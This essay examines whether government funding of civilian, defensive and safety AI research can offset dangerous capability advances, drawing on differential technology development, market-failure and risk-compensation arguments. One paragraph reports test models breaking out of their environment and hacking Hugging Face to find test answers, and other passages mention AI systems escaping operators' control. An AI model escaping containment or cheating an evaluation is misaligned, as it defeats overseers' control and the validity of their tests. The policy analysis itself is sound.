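# Can Public Funding of Civilian AI Research Offset Dangerous Capability Advances?

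## What it means to offset dangerous AI with public research money

Governments worried about the dangers of advanced AI have two broad ways to respond. One is capability restraint, which means slowing, limiting or stopping the development or deployment of more capable systems. The other is to leave that development unrestricted and publicly fund civilian AI research that is benign or protective, in the hope that its benefits will keep the danger under control. This second strategy has no settled name, but it can be described as "balancing by investment".

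A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could contribute to large-scale harm, either through misuse or because its operators lose control of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that current AI models have outperformed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biochemical misuse, and that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. The statement has more than 100 contributors, and its lead writers are Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev.

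The usual argument for public funding is that private firms spend too little on protection. Safety research is expensive before it yields anything, and once a firm publishes a method, its competitors can use it for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives these two features as reasons to suspect that exploratory safety research is undersupplied, and therefore calls public grants essential. This argument is about safety research and does not automatically extend to everything a government might fund as beneficial AI.

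### Three kinds of spending

General civilian research is publicly funded AI research for health, science, industry or public services, with no specific protective aim. Examples include models that read mammograms or forecast crop yields.

Defensive research develops technology that protects people or systems from attack or accident, such as vaccines, pathogen detection or software repair. One publicly funded example is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to build systems that find and fix software flaws automatically. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends such projects as an early form of government support for cyber defenders.

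Safety research makes AI systems themselves less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend), robustness (keeping it reliable under unusual or hostile conditions) and evaluation (finding out what it can and will do).

Debates often conflate research that makes AI models safer with research that makes society harder to attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both in one AI safety research agenda, which covers alignment methods as well as "societal resilience", such as faster software patching and better screening of commercial DNA orders. Grouping them is sensible in a list of things worth funding, but it makes it harder to tell what the funding does, because alignment changes the AI model, while DNA screening works the same way whichever model an attacker used, or if the attacker used none.

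### How each kind might lower risk

Public spending could draw people, compute or investment away from dangerous work. General civilian research has to rely almost entirely on this effect, since a better crop forecast, for example, neither stops an attack nor changes how a frontier system behaves. Whether it works depends on which activities lose resources. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a leading AI lab that initially devotes 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to paying customers. If the lab takes extra safety compute from its customers, new capabilities still arrive on schedule. The frontier slows only if the compute comes from capability research, and even then the slowdown is less than proportional. Under Gan's assumption about how strongly progress responds to compute, halving capability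 research's share cuts its pace by about 29 per cent.

Gan writes about one regulated lab, not a government grant, but a grant raises the same question. A medical AI programme draws talent away from frontier labs if it hires one of their engineers, but not if it hires someone who would otherwise have taught statistics. According to the Singapore statement, AI investment in 2026 is on course to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy, so a research council would also need to draw away something the labs cannot easily replace.

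Defensive research instead protects the targets of attack. A vaccine works against a pathogen whether or not an AI model helped to make the pathogen, and no attacker can exploit a software flaw once it is repaired. Defenders therefore don't need the cooperation of the people building dangerous systems. This is a large advantage where the danger comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove. But protection reaches only the people who take the vaccine or install the patch, and a defence designed for human attackers may do little against an AI system that has escaped its operators' control.

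Safety research aims to make the capable systems themselves safer, so it bears most directly on loss of control. But it depends on developers using the results, and a government that funds an excellent alignment technique may have no way to get it into commercial models. Existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which concludes that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

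### Differential technology development

The idea of protecting people by speeding up the right inventions is old. In *Differential Technology Development* (2024), Sandberg finds an early version in the Mohists, a school of thought in China's Warring States period that spread knowledge of siege defence in the hope of making aggressive war impractical.

The modern statement of this idea comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Nielsen (2024) reproduces and annotates in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom observed that bans are imperfect. An imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may be good enough, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots, a prominent fear at the time, could be fatal. Governments and funders can, however, influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom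 therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological warfare agents for as long as possible. Bostrom counted developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them. Much general civilian AI research seems to be neutral in this sense.

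Twenty years later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, recast the idea as a tool for research funders and regulators. They distinguish three classes of risk-reducing technology, for which Sandberg, one of the co-authors, supplies examples:

- Safety technologies modify the risky technology. Permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, are one case. The military resented them, installation lagged for years, and someone may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.
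- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology as it is and reduce the harm it does. Universal vaccines against a whole class of pathogens would be an example.
- Substitute technologies deliver the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does for fossil fuels.

Safety and defensive technologies correspond closely to safety and defensive research, but substitutes are harder to place. A publicly funded AI system for drug design might count as a substitute, but only if people used it instead of a riskier general-purpose model. If they used both, it would only add to the world's stock of AI.

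Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach requires that people be able to anticipate what a technology will do and to change its timing. For AI, the first condition is harder to meet. Nielsen points out that a missile shield, which looks defensive, could make its owner more willing to strike first. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, arguing that it could help with other threats, including nanotechnology. Few people concerned with AI risk would include it now. Sandberg concedes that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed.

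Bostrom originally proposed both speeding up protective work and slowing down dangerous work. The peer-reviewed version of the Sandbrink paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps both and still lists delaying or halting risky technologies as an option. Balancing by investment keeps only the speeding up. Sandberg comes closest to defending that choice. He argues that acceleration deserves more attention because bans often fail and because new funding excites people, whereas limits meet resistance, but he still considers slowing potentially important.

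Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in 24 months and an adequate defence in 36, leaving a year of exposure. Public money that brings the defence forward by eight months cuts the exposure to four months. If the same research also brings the dangerous capability forward by three months, the exposure rises to seven. A government that could also delay the capability would have a second way to reduce the exposure, but one that only funds research has to rely entirely on speeding up the defence, even to make up for the months its own research added.

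### The economic terms

Crowding in happens when public research spending leads private organisations to spend more on research. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, estimate that a 10 per cent rise in government-financed research leads to a 5 to 6 per cent rise in privately funded research. Crowding out happens when public spending leads private organisations to spend less, or when they lose scarce researchers and equipment to the public programme, as when a new national institute hires the evaluation team of a small safety company. Economists have argued for decades over which effect is more common. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, a survey of 35 years of statistical studies, calls the findings ambivalent.

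Whether crowding in or crowding out is desirable depends on the government's goal. A government that funds safety research wants to crowd private money in. One that funds general civilian research to draw effort away from dangerous work hopes to crowd out that work specifically, and crowding in could defeat the purpose by attracting more private money to AI development generally.

Additionality is the research that happens only because the public money was spent. If a lab had already budgeted for a set of safety tests and a ministry then pays for them, the additionality is zero, however good the tests are.

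Dual-use spillover occurs when the results of benign research also help someone build a dangerous capability. A program that finds software flaws so that engineers can repair them will also find flaws for attackers. Gan notes that even legitimate safety work can advance capability, and that outsiders struggle to tell the two apart.

Net risk is expected harm after counting both the protection and the danger an investment adds. For example, a vaccine programme that must grow a lethal virus lowers the expected deaths from an outbreak but raises the chance of a laboratory accident, and net risk includes both. Such trade-offs are common even for well-regarded technologies. *The low‐carbon risk society* lists twelve trade-offs for solar energy alone.

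### Three tests for an offset

An investment counts as an offset only if it passes three tests. It must fund research that would not have happened otherwise. The protection that research provides must be greater than its dual-use spillover. And net risk must be lower than it would have been without the investment.

The spillover test covers only what the research itself puts into the world, while the net-risk test also covers how everyone responds to it. A lab might release a model earlier because the new defences look reassuring, or a minister might shelve a planned limit because the research centre already counts as action. Either response could raise net risk even if the project produced no dual-use results.

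Comparing a proposal with what would have happened without it is standard in public spending. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), its guidance on appraising proposals, tells officials to carry a "business as usual" case through to the shortlist as the benchmark for every other option. It also tells them to adjust for the proven tendency of appraisals to be over-optimistic. With AI, the business-as-usual case is getting more dangerous, so an investment can pass the net-risk test while total risk climbs every year, provided risk would have climbed faster without it. Slowing that climb is worth having, but "offset" suggests that the added protection cancels all of the added danger, a condition that economic models state as an inequality.

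Governments tend to report on their programmes by counting grants, papers or repaired flaws. Grant counts measure only what a programme puts in, and although papers are a result, it takes much more work to get from a paper to lower risk. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, examined the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences. A funder could close that gap by paying for 126 more defence papers, but no system would be safer until someone used the defences. Zhang observes that proving an attack works is often an academic problem, while making a system robust can become an industrial one. Paper counts can also understate defensive work, because companies may not publish their working defences.

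Repaired flaws are better evidence, since a repair changes software that people run. But the number of repairs means little without the number of flaws still open. Suppose attackers can find 200 usable flaws a year and defenders repair 100 of them first. New AI tools then let attackers find 2,000, and a public programme raises repairs to 500. Repairs have risen fivefold, but the number of flaws left open has grown from 100 to 1,500. Without the programme it would have been 1,900, so the programme did help, but nobody could tell that from the 500 repairs alone.

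Even a count of disasters would be weak evidence of whether a programme had reduced the risk of the worst harms. If a programme halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of ten years without one would be about 90 per cent, compared with 82 per cent without the programme. Ten such years would therefore hardly distinguish a programme that worked from one that did nothing.

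## The case for public investment in safety and defence

Supporters of public investment start from a mismatch between who pays for protection and who benefits from it. Suppose an AI company could spend $30 million to develop a method that makes its models much harder to misuse. The method would save the company $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and save everyone else $200 million by preventing attacks. The company would lose $20 million by developing it, even though the benefit to society would far exceed the cost.

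Economists call the $200 million a positive externality, a benefit to people who did not pay for it. Haykel uses the idea in *AI Security Tax Incentives* to explain why leading developers spend far more on new capabilities than on security. Haykel was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US non-profit that campaigns on technology policy.

Even if the company's managers cared about the $200 million and accepted the loss, rivals that put the same $30 million into capabilities would have a better product the next year and could copy the safety method once it was published. Each company therefore does best if a competitor pays, and several companies that all want the method may go on waiting for one another. Haykel gives the example of OpenAI, which in 2023 promised 20 per cent of its compute to a new team working on severe risks. Less than a year later the company disbanded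 the team and both its leaders resigned, one complaining of a struggle to get compute. This is what one would expect if the argument is right, but a single case cannot show that competition was the cause.

Companies do pay for some kinds of protection. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, expects them to fix failures that cost them customers or expose them to liability, such as bad customer service from a chatbot or a crash by a self-driving car. Kraprayoon sees three gaps:

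- Understanding the unexpected capabilities of new models takes expensive basic research with little immediate commercial return.
- Securing AI infrastructure against foreign states takes years, and companies may not coordinate on it without a clear sign of demand.
- When many AI agents interact and something goes wrong, it may be unclear who is liable.

The market-failure argument applies especially well to AI agents, because companies do not save money by preventing damage if courts cannot tell whose agent caused it.

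In July 2026, OpenAI announced that two models under test had broken out of their closed environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* also uses this incident to argue that even companies willing to invest make slow progress, because developers cannot inspect a model line by line as they would ordinary software. This is a weaker reason for public money than the externality, since the research is just as hard for a government. But a government can wait longer for results and does not need to sell them.

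### What the money would buy

ARI's best-developed proposal is a 25 per cent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group was pitching it to Republicans for that year's budget package. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities.

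The size of the incentive depends on details that the proposal leaves unclear. Haykel imagines a developer with $40 million of qualifying research and calculates a benefit of $10 million, but describes this sum as income exempt from tax. At the US federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, the exemption would save the developer only $2.1 million, whereas a true credit would take the full $10 million off its tax bill. Haykel also applies the 25 per cent to all the research, not just the increase, so a developer that went from $39 million to $40 million would get the same reward as one that started from zero. Credits work best on projects that almost break even, and even with a true credit the company would still lose $12.5 million on the $30 million method described above.

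Kraprayoon would spend public money more directly, through a research consortium led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return they would get government-funded researchers working on their problems, early access to results and full commercial rights. A fellowship for early-career researchers, including a budget for small, fast grants, would cost about $40 million a year. Agencies could also start without new money by moving 5 to 10 per cent of their existing AI research funds into security and assurance. That would change the mix of public AI research without increasing the total, which is an advantage if general AI research also speeds up dangerous capabilities.

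The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has assembled a wider set of projects in *Preparing for Launch*. In the foreword, Fist, Burga and Hwang say they looked for work that companies are unlikely to do by default and that could be finished or fully set up by 2030. The projects include automatically hardening the open-source code that critical infrastructure relies on, and detecting new pathogens from genetic samples. Fist and colleagues estimate that existing research on AI misuse and misalignment accounts for about 2 per cent of AI papers and roughly $100 million a year in spending. They admit that almost any proposal looks small beside private investment in AI.

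### Defensive acceleration

The most popular version of the case for defensive research comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. His essay *My Techno-Optimism* (Buterin, 2023) proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. The name plays on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress in general. Buterin shares much of its enthusiasm but argues that the profit motive alone will not lead to the right technologies. He says solar panels improved so much because concern about climate change led governments and companies to fund the research. His other main example is the recovery of the ozone layer, which he credits to international agreements such as the Montreal Protocol. That treaty restricts chemicals, so it is better evidence for deliberate action than for funding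 in particular.

Buterin also values defence because it reduces the need for coercion. If software is secure, governments have less reason to chase every hacker, and if vaccines arrive quickly they have less reason to police people who might spread a disease. He is likewise wary of letting the state choose which projects to fund. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for strong public-goods funding of open-source defensive work, but wants it allocated in decentralised ways, because central planners can abuse their power and funders tend to favour whatever sounds good. In a scheme he calls deep funding, human jurors compare projects in pairs and competing AI models extend those judgements to the rest. His proposals therefore differ from a national research programme.

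Matt Clifford, an investor who advised the British government on creating its AI Safety Institute, contrasts two approaches in *Introducing def/acc at EF* (2024). One is to "blunt the spear", which means banning or regulating a technology. The other is to "strengthen the shield" with better defensive technology, which he calls "close to a free lunch". His essay launched a programme to fund defensive start-ups. Where such companies can find paying customers, the market-failure argument is weaker and public money could do more elsewhere. Vaccines for poorer countries are a more likely candidate for public funding. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, recalls that GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine, then largely shelved it in favour of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology.

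Moulange supports defensive acceleration but thinks its advocates have rarely developed it beyond a slogan. He asks governments to pick a strategically important field and find the technologies within it that favour defenders. He wants them to develop those technologies sooner or further than ones that favour attackers or neither side, and to make sure defenders can use them.

Moulange's own field, biology, shows how selective the choice has to be. Drawing on work by the research organisation RAND, he lists four advantages for attackers. A pathogen copies itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. One vial of a deadly pathogen costs far less than billions of vaccine doses. An attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. Attackers can also keep trying until someone stops them, and a single successful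 pandemic attack is a disaster. Defenders, however, have more money and better facilities, and can mostly work in the open.

Moulange concludes that tools which help attackers and defenders equally are not enough. AI protein design can improve vaccines, but it can improve pathogens about as easily, and the attackers' other advantages then decide the outcome. He prefers microbial forensics, which can show whether someone engineered a pathogen and perhaps which laboratory it came from. Forensics doesn't help attackers and may deter those who fear retaliation, though it would do little to stop a group that doesn't fear it.

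Moulange thinks people most often neglect the last step, getting tools to defenders. Researchers may promise that their tool will speed up vaccine development even though nobody has asked vaccine developers whether they need it or can run it. He wants funders to consult users beforehand, give them early prototypes and run randomised trials of how much a tool helps expert defenders. AI companies already run similar trials to see how much their models help novices with biology.

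### Preparing for capabilities that spread

Supporters also argue that dangerous capabilities will spread no matter what any one government restricts. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, points out that the best model costs more to train each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of capability falls fast. If that cost fell tenfold a year, a capability that took $100 million to reach would cost $100,000 three years later. A government might be able to track the few computing clusters that can train a frontier model, but it would eventually have to monitor laptops to keep an older capability from terrorists.

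Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments can use it to help infrastructure operators improve their security, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many strains. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. They are encouraged by earlier bug-finding tools, which anyone could download but which came to be used mainly for defence. A few months may be enough to repair a program, but it is far too short to build a vaccine factory, so a shorter buffer means that more protection has to be in place before anyone knows exactly what the threat will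 be.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling AI's spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also blocks beneficial uses, so societal adaptation should complement such controls. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) argues that export controls cannot keep up with software that is easy to copy. It proposes a "digital immune system" of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like and respond to departures from it.

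This argument supports defensive research more strongly than safety research, because safety research works only if developers adopt it. Restrictions can still help, since any delay lengthens the buffer, and Toner favours limited delays for that reason. She does not extend the argument to the danger of AI systems escaping human control, where she is much less confident that adaptation would work.

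### Is spending politically easier?

Moulange describes restrictions on AI as "at best, unpalatable". Research spending is politically easier. Fox (2025), of the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, argues in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* that low public concern and international competition leave lawmakers with little to gain from safety rules. Fox proposes funding alignment research, which is cheap, relatively non-partisan and open to countries without leading AI companies.

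Fox estimates that the world spends less than $400 million a year on alignment, about 0.3 per cent of the venture capital invested in AI start-ups in 2024. This upper limit is deliberately generous and includes government safety institutes, which helps explain why it is well above the Institute for Progress figure. Fox calculates that the total would rise almost tenfold if the 11 countries that had established or promised such institutes put 1 per cent of their government research budgets into a Global Alignment Fund.

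Public investment also needs no treaty. Limits on AI development are hard to sustain if each country fears its rivals will cheat, but a country that secures its own hospitals and power grid benefits whatever its rivals do. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) goes further and argues that countries that cope well with recurring AI accidents could overtake those that won the initial race to build the technology. Alignment research is different, because rivals can use the published results for free. Governments may then wait for one another to fund it, as companies do, which is a good reason to pool the money as Fox suggests.

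US experience only partly supports the claim that spending is easier than regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reports that the fiscal 2026 appropriations bill allots up to $55 million for AI research and measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Reliable AI Research Act, which ARI supports as a first step towards funding assurance research, has moved more slowly. Senator Maggie Hassan introduced it in December 2025, and WTFVote's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025) lists its referral to a committee as the latest action.

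Some regulation has gone ahead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that three states have passed frontier safety laws and that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models, using criteria it has not specified. Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience but acknowledge that it can be politically harder than regulation. A president can restrict companies by executive order, but protecting schools, hospitals and power grids requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate. A modest research grant may well be easier to approve than a licensing law, but protecting a country is a much larger undertaking.

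### Where supporters still want limits

Few of these writers think investment is enough for every danger. Fist and colleagues suggest faster defence may be enough in cybersecurity, where the same AI tools can find flaws and help repair them quickly. In parts of biology they also want controls on access, because vaccines and germ-killing lamps would reach people too slowly in the worst pandemics. They recommend that companies selling synthetic DNA screen orders and customers.

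Buterin moved in the same direction. The objection he found most compelling was that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, too soon for defensive technology to mature. In response, he supported legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their continued use every week. He regards both measures as stopgaps to allow time to build defences.

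Fox likewise presents the alignment fund as a stopgap until public opinion allows stronger measures, and accepts that alignment may be unsolvable. He argues that policymakers would at least learn this from a failed programme. But they would first have to recognise the failure, which is difficult when researchers can always reasonably ask for more time.

Supporters also distinguish protective research from research that is useful but not protective. Buterin classes nuclear power as good for human flourishing but neutral between attack and defence. Fist and colleagues want governments to fund this second kind of research anyway. They cite an estimate that a set of achievable medical technologies, including better malaria and tuberculosis vaccines, would save about 3.6 million lives a year. Saving those lives is a strong reason to fund the research, whether or not it reduces the danger from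 AI.

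## The case that public investment cannot offset the danger

The simplest objection to offsetting danger with public investment is that the investment adds benefits without reducing the danger. A public programme that trains an AI model to find tumours in scans may save many lives, but it does not make any dangerous model safer.

Suppose AI creates a 1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, an expected loss of 100,000 lives a year. If the tumour programme saved 100,000 lives a year, it would match that expected loss and might well deserve funding, but the yearly chance of catastrophe would still be 1 per cent. Research lowers net risk only if it has some causal link to the danger, and general civilian research often has none.

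Sandberg favours funding protective technology, but his conditions for success help explain why much useful research would not protect anyone from AI. He takes three of them from Sarewitz and Nelson's work on technological fixes. The technology has to act directly on the cause of the problem, people have to be able to judge its effects by criteria that few dispute, and the research should improve an existing standard technical core. A software patch does well on all three because it removes the flaw, engineers can check whether the old attack still works, and companies have issued patches for decades. Alignment research acts on the cause but does worse on the other two, because researchers have no agreed test of whether a very capable system is aligned and may still lack the core method. The tumour model fails the first condition because it does not act on the cause of the danger from AI.

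Supporters can answer that beneficial technology sometimes displaces the harmful kind, as solar power displaces coal. Sandberg notes that the price of a solar module falls by about 20 per cent each time cumulative shipments double, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 per cent. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago, a technology founder, credits subsidies with sustaining renewable energy until it could compete. He wants similar support for AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. But solar panels can take coal plants' customers because they produce the same electricity. A tumour model cannot write software or answer a chemist's questions, so it cannot take a general-purpose model's users in the same way.

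A research council would also struggle to slow a frontier lab by hiring away its key researchers, because it could not easily match their pay. Drago thinks AI depends on scarce talent more than any other field in recent memory, and recounts that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when the researcher refused, reportedly raised the offer by half a billion.

### Would the dangerous technology arrive anyway?

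Another objection is that funding can change what researchers work on, but that this doesn't matter in the long run. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed the "technological completion conjecture" that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, research money can bring some capabilities forward, but the neglected ones still arrive later, either by an indirect route or once general progress has made them so easy that a tiny effort is enough. A government that funded vaccines but not pathogen engineering would therefore only delay engineered pathogens.

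Sandberg gives another reason to expect that somebody will build a technology even when everyone should avoid it. Suppose 20 well-meaning laboratories could each release a harmful technology, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 64 per cent, and with 100 laboratories it is more than 99 per cent. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse, but points out that the same effect helps protective research, since a useful vaccine needs only one willing funder.

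Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further than Bostrom. Writing for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, they argue that human choices have little effect on which technologies people develop or in what order. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day.

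If the claim about order is correct, public investment cannot offset the danger. The completion conjecture alone does not support that conclusion, because it implies that defences will also be developed and leaves open whether they or the dangerous capabilities will come first. Bostrom says the outcome may depend on the order, as well as on the laws and institutions in place at the time.

Simultaneous invention is weak evidence for a fixed order. It suggests that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist, but two inventions with separate prerequisites could still come in either order. Drago observes that nobody has to make a bigger arrow before making a bigger shield, and that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have prevented the great epidemics in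 the Americas. Even Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology, and a delay may give a late defence enough time.

Determinism is also an awkward argument for people who would rather restrict AI, because it counts against restrictions too. Sandberg reviews bans on products ranging from margarine to blinding lasers and finds that none was completely effective.

A more practical difficulty is knowing which technologies to speed up. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive, because they might help humans keep up with AI. Others call them just as obviously offensive, because companies or governments might use them to influence people's thoughts. He finds the distinction clear enough for existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, but wonders whether it is useful for predicting the long-run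 effects of new ones. If his doubt is justified, funders can be more confident about repairing known weaknesses than about trying to shape the distant future.

### Safer cars and faster drivers

Even research that acts directly on the danger may achieve less than engineers expect, because people who feel protected may take more risks. The classic example of this effect, known as risk compensation, is car safety. In the 1960s the US government made a set of safety features mandatory, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman compared the number of deaths with his estimate of how many there would have been without the rules, and concluded that drivers had probably responded by taking more risks. He later said in *Sam Peltzman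 Thinks You Should Belt Up* that the rules caused more accidents but the accidents did less harm, so the number of drivers killed did not change.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) express the mechanism in equations in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. An airbag's net effect on the risk of injury is β₁ + β₂β₃, where β₁ is the airbag's effect at a given speed, β₂ is the risk that each unit of speed adds, and β₃ is the extra speed the airbag encourages. The first term is negative and the second positive, and theory alone does not determine which is larger. Engineers initially estimated that airbags would cut the chance of injury by 20 per cent. If drivers' response raised that chance by a quarter, the benefit would vanish, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

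Winston and colleagues then studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag. Neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers suggest drivers gave up the extra safety to make quicker trips. But the original sample contained only 32 accidents with even a possible injury, probably too few to rule out a worthwhile benefit.

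Other studies find that riskier driving offsets much less of the safety gain. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some risk compensation, but far too little to cancel the engineering gains. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) concluded that seat belts save lives, though fewer than the official US estimate implied. Peltzman now calls his original study "a primitive piece of work" and says that his critics dispute the size of the effect, not the theory.

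Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) extended Cohen and Einav's analysis to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*. They found that deaths of vehicle occupants fell by 5 to 9 per cent under laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. If belted drivers had become more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but most estimates show no such rise. A few show one, mainly when the analysis gives more weight to populous states that had tightened a weaker law.

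Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, distrust much of the wider literature because it relies on police crash reports, which leave out the accidents that never happened. Comparisons of whole states avoid that problem. Maheshri and Winston also report that the US road death rate fell by about 3 per cent a year from 1920 to 2010, or more than 90 per cent in total. Drivers evidently did not cancel out all the gains from safer cars and roads by driving less carefully.

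### Competing developers

Racing drivers may be a better guide to how AI companies behave, because both compete. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a theoretical model in which AI developers may use safety gains to build more capable systems. Suppose a developer will accept a 2 per cent chance of disaster, and a new safety method halves the risk from its current system to 1 per cent. The developer can keep that system at the lower risk, or build a more capable one that brings the risk back up to 2 per cent. If a rival is close behind, the developer has a strong reason to build the more capable system, and competition can wipe out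 the whole safety gain.

In the model, a small safety improvement may do more good at a reckless company than at a fairly careful one. The reckless company is building the most capable system it can, so it cannot turn extra safety into extra capability. The careful company has been holding back, and the improvement gives it a reason to build a more capable system. Large enough improvements help in both cases. A safety improvement can also raise total risk in the model, but Modeling Cooperation thinks this is very unlikely in practice.

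Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find a similar pattern among rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. If the rivals are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can encourage deployment, which reduces or reverses the benefit. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) concludes that subsidies for the more responsible developers do not reliably improve safety either when the recipients are only a little more careful than their competitors. All of these results come from theoretical models, not from observing AI companies.

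Supporters can reply by making a different assumption about companies. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. If the developer will accept a 10 per cent slowdown, it will reject a safety method that slows it by 20 per cent and adopt one that slows it by 5 per cent. Research that reduces the slowdown from safety methods therefore leads to more protection.

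The disagreement is over how developers respond to better safety methods. A developer willing to sacrifice a fixed amount for safety will become safer, while one willing to accept a fixed level of risk will build more capable systems that are no safer. The seat-belt studies suggest that ordinary drivers keep most of the safety they gain, but AI developers may keep less because, unlike drivers, they can go out of business if a competitor overtakes them.

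### When a defence looks like a threat

The steps a state takes to make itself safer can also make its rivals less safe and provoke them to respond, a problem that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed as the security dilemma.

Nielsen's example of the missile shield proposed by Ronald Reagan shows how a defence can increase danger. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike. If the Soviet Union expected 100 of its missiles to survive an American attack, and the shield could stop 90 per cent of them, only ten would get through, which an American president might think bearable. Soviet planners could restore the old threat by building enough missiles for 1,000 to survive, or they might consider attacking before the shield was ready. Many analysts feared that the shield would be destabilising in this way, though their fears are not evidence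 of how often defences provoke an attack.

Much defensive research does not threaten a rival's ability to retaliate. A vaccine stockpile, for example, does not stop missiles, although Nielsen notes that a country could develop vaccines as part of a plan for biological war. Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when rivals can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Repairing a hospital's software is plainly defensive, but a rival could reasonably see a state programme for finding software flaws as preparation for an attack.

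### Funding in place of rules

Research money can also leave a country less protected if ministers use it as an excuse to drop a rule that would have bound developers. If the rule would have cut the risk by 10 per cent and the research cuts it by 3 per cent, the country faces more risk than it would have under the rule, even though the research succeeded.

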